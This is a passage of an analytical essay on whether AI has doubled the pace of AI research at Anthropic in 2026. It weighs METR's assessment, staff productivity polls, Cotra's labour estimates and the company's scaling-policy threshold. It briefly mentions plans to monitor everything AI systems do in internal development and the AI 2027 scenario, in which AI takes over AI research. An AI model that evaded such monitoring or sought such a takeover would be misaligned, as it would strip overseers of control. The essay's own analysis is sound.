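A more direct measure is the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that it does the work while people supervise. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reports that this share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a weakness because a model's estimate of another model's contribution may be wrong.

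Even if the ratings are accurate, 26% is too little to double the pace by itself. By the formula for partly automated work, making 26% of the work instantaneous and leaving the rest alone gives a speed-up of at most

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35.

So if AI accounts for most of a doubling, it must also be helping a great deal with work that people lead. This fits what Anthropic employees told METR, which is that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. AI systems could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a new model, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

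It also fits the experiment Salvaggio describes, in which agents did all the engineering but produced poor research. Assistants like these can speed up a company considerably, as long as its own researchers still choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed.

### What the staff say

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than any of these measures show. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5.

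Infobae reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a gain for one person doesn't necessarily speed up a whole company, since programmers who all finish early may then have to wait for the same cluster of chips.

It is also unclear what "12 times as productive" means. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from an earlier model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including hours spent in meetings, reading and thinking. It called a gain that large very unlikely. An engineer who spends half her time coding and then starts coding four times as fast finishes the same work in 62.5% of the time, so she is 1.6 times as fast overall.

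People also tend to speed up most on work that is worth less. A researcher with an AI assistant might make thirty graphs in the time that ten used to take, but would never have bothered with most of the extra twenty. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools, but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the measure. When asked the same question about value for different dates, they estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR thinks these answers may be too high.

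In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

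A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. In the trial that METR (2026) described in February, 57 software developers, paid $50 an hour, listed the tasks they were about to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. METR could then compare how long the two groups of tasks took.

But METR found that wider use of AI was making such trials harder to run. A developer with ten tasks might hate to do three of them without AI. If she leaves those three out of the trial, it will miss the tasks on which AI helps most. Developers will be more tempted to do this as AI becomes more useful. A company could make its researchers work without AI for a month, but it would lose a lot of research if AI turned out to speed up their work greatly.

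### How much faster the researchers must be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) tries to estimate the same quantity by working backward from the doubled pace to how much faster the researchers must have become to produce it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each contributes one unit of progress a year and compute keeps growing at the same rate, a company that wants to double its total progress from two units to four has to triple its algorithmic progress from one unit to three.

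Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important and can partly replace each other, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research output then rises with the square root of labour, and making it three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. The answer depends on how much of the earlier progress came from algorithms:

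| Share of earlier progress from algorithms | Algorithmic progress needed | Research labour needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| Two thirds | 2.5 times as fast | 6 times |
| Half | 3 times as fast | 9 times |
| One third | 4 times as fast | 16 times |

Cotra allows that the speed-up may be smaller or that AI may have caused only part of it, and settles on 4 to 9 times. She then raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so a company needs more and more labour to keep up its new pace.

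She finds it striking that this is close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls. The agreement is weak evidence, because both numbers could easily have been different. For example, if labour had a weight of one third instead of one half, tripling algorithmic progress would take 27 times the labour.

The calculation is more informative about compute bottlenecks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour can only double research output, which is less than every figure in the middle column. If METR is right that AI caused most of a doubling, then either compute limits research less than this, or AI is doing something besides adding labour, such as choosing better experiments. Either possibility would favour premise (5).

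METR also looked directly for bottlenecks and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of several of these limits changed more than once as it learned more. The finding is also limited evidence about premise (5) in the long run, because a shortage of power or chips could take more than a year to develop.

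### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A doubled pace does not imply self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's compute and staff were still growing in 2026. In the example with one unit of progress from compute and three from algorithms, freezing compute would immediately cut the pace from four units to three. Algorithmic progress would then slow too, as ideas got harder to find, unless each improvement in the models added enough research labour to compensate.

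The doubling was also a single change of pace. AECI scores rose along one line until about October 2025 and along a steeper one afterwards. If progress were accelerating continuously, the line would keep getting steeper, but a year of scores is too little to show whether it does.

How much this matters can be seen by counting progress in "old years", the amount that Anthropic used to achieve in one year. It now gets through about two old years in each calendar year. The time it will need for the next 20 old years depends on what happens to the pace:

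| Pace from now on | Time for the next 20 old years |
|---|---:|
| Stays at two old years per year | 10 years |
| Rises by one after every two old years of progress | 4 years |
| Doubles after every two old years of progress | 2 years |

All three cases look the same today, but in the last one any amount of further progress fits into two years, as in Solomonoff's series for computing speed.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), takes the assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had expected, because AI is already speeding up research more than he had realised. He takes it as only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating after full automation with compute held fixed.

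The futurist and writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects it to progress very fast compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing down.

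Cunningham and colleagues' calibration gives a much smaller gap. The loop needs research productivity to rise 15% per index point, and they estimate that it rose 9%. But the 9% relies on the staff's claim of a fourfold gain over 16 points. If the true gain was 1.6-fold, each point added only 3%, and the loop was five times too weak. If it was 1.3-fold, the loop was about nine times too weak. Naam may have reached his figure another way, but much of the disagreement could come from how much people believe the staff's claim.

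In his September essay, published before METR's assessment, Naam argued, among other things, that the data showed no sign of runaway acceleration. That is still true if "runaway" means a pace that keeps rising, but a doubling at one of the leading companies is a much larger change than he suggests. The doubling also makes a productivity gain as low as 1.3 hard to believe for Anthropic in October 2026, unless METR is badly wrong about the cause. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

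### Anthropic's own warning line

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." Cotra explains that the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything its AI systems do in its own development work.

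Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less sure of this than before because its models had begun to reach the top scores on its most concrete tests, so those tests could no longer measure further improvement.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL, METR also found that the public report understated the overall acceleration. Anthropic then wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

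It is unclear whether the pace has doubled, because the estimate of 1.9 is almost exactly at the threshold and its confidence interval extends well to both sides. The policy's baseline is also the fastest sustained rate of the earlier period, while METR's is the rate over the whole period, which may have been lower. This uncertainty is a problem for a company that wants to take precautions before a threshold is crossed. If the pace is rising quickly, it may rise a good deal further in the months it takes to confirm a doubling.

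### How forecasters use the evidence

Few forecasters expected a speed-up this large so soon. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The assessment also puts events several months ahead of AI 2027, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research. Mowshowitz had expected roughly what METR found and changed his forecast only slightly.

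Cotra calls the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This resembles the last row of the table of old years, with an even shorter interval between doublings. The assessment provides evidence that the pace has risen once, but little evidence about whether the acceleration will compound.

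Forecasts made before the assessment gave later dates. In February 2026, Kwa described a simple model with eight parameters that predicted that 99% of AI research and development would be automated in about 2032. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but a company's target is a weaker guide than a forecast because it also serves to attract staff and investors.

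These dates are for different events. Kwa's is for automating nearly all the work, OpenAI's is for a system that can advance research on deep learning and alignment, and Cotra's is for superintelligence. Reaching the first two wouldn't guarantee the third, because full automation alone doesn't ensure further acceleration.

The blogger who published and introduced Naam's essay is agnostic about an explosion. He doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because AI is improving so quickly that he expects the systems of 2040 to seem godlike either way. His view is compatible with the bootstrapping argument, whose conclusion doesn't require an explosion. But the pace matters a great deal to anyone who has to make the machines safe, because ten years allow many more tests and corrections than two.
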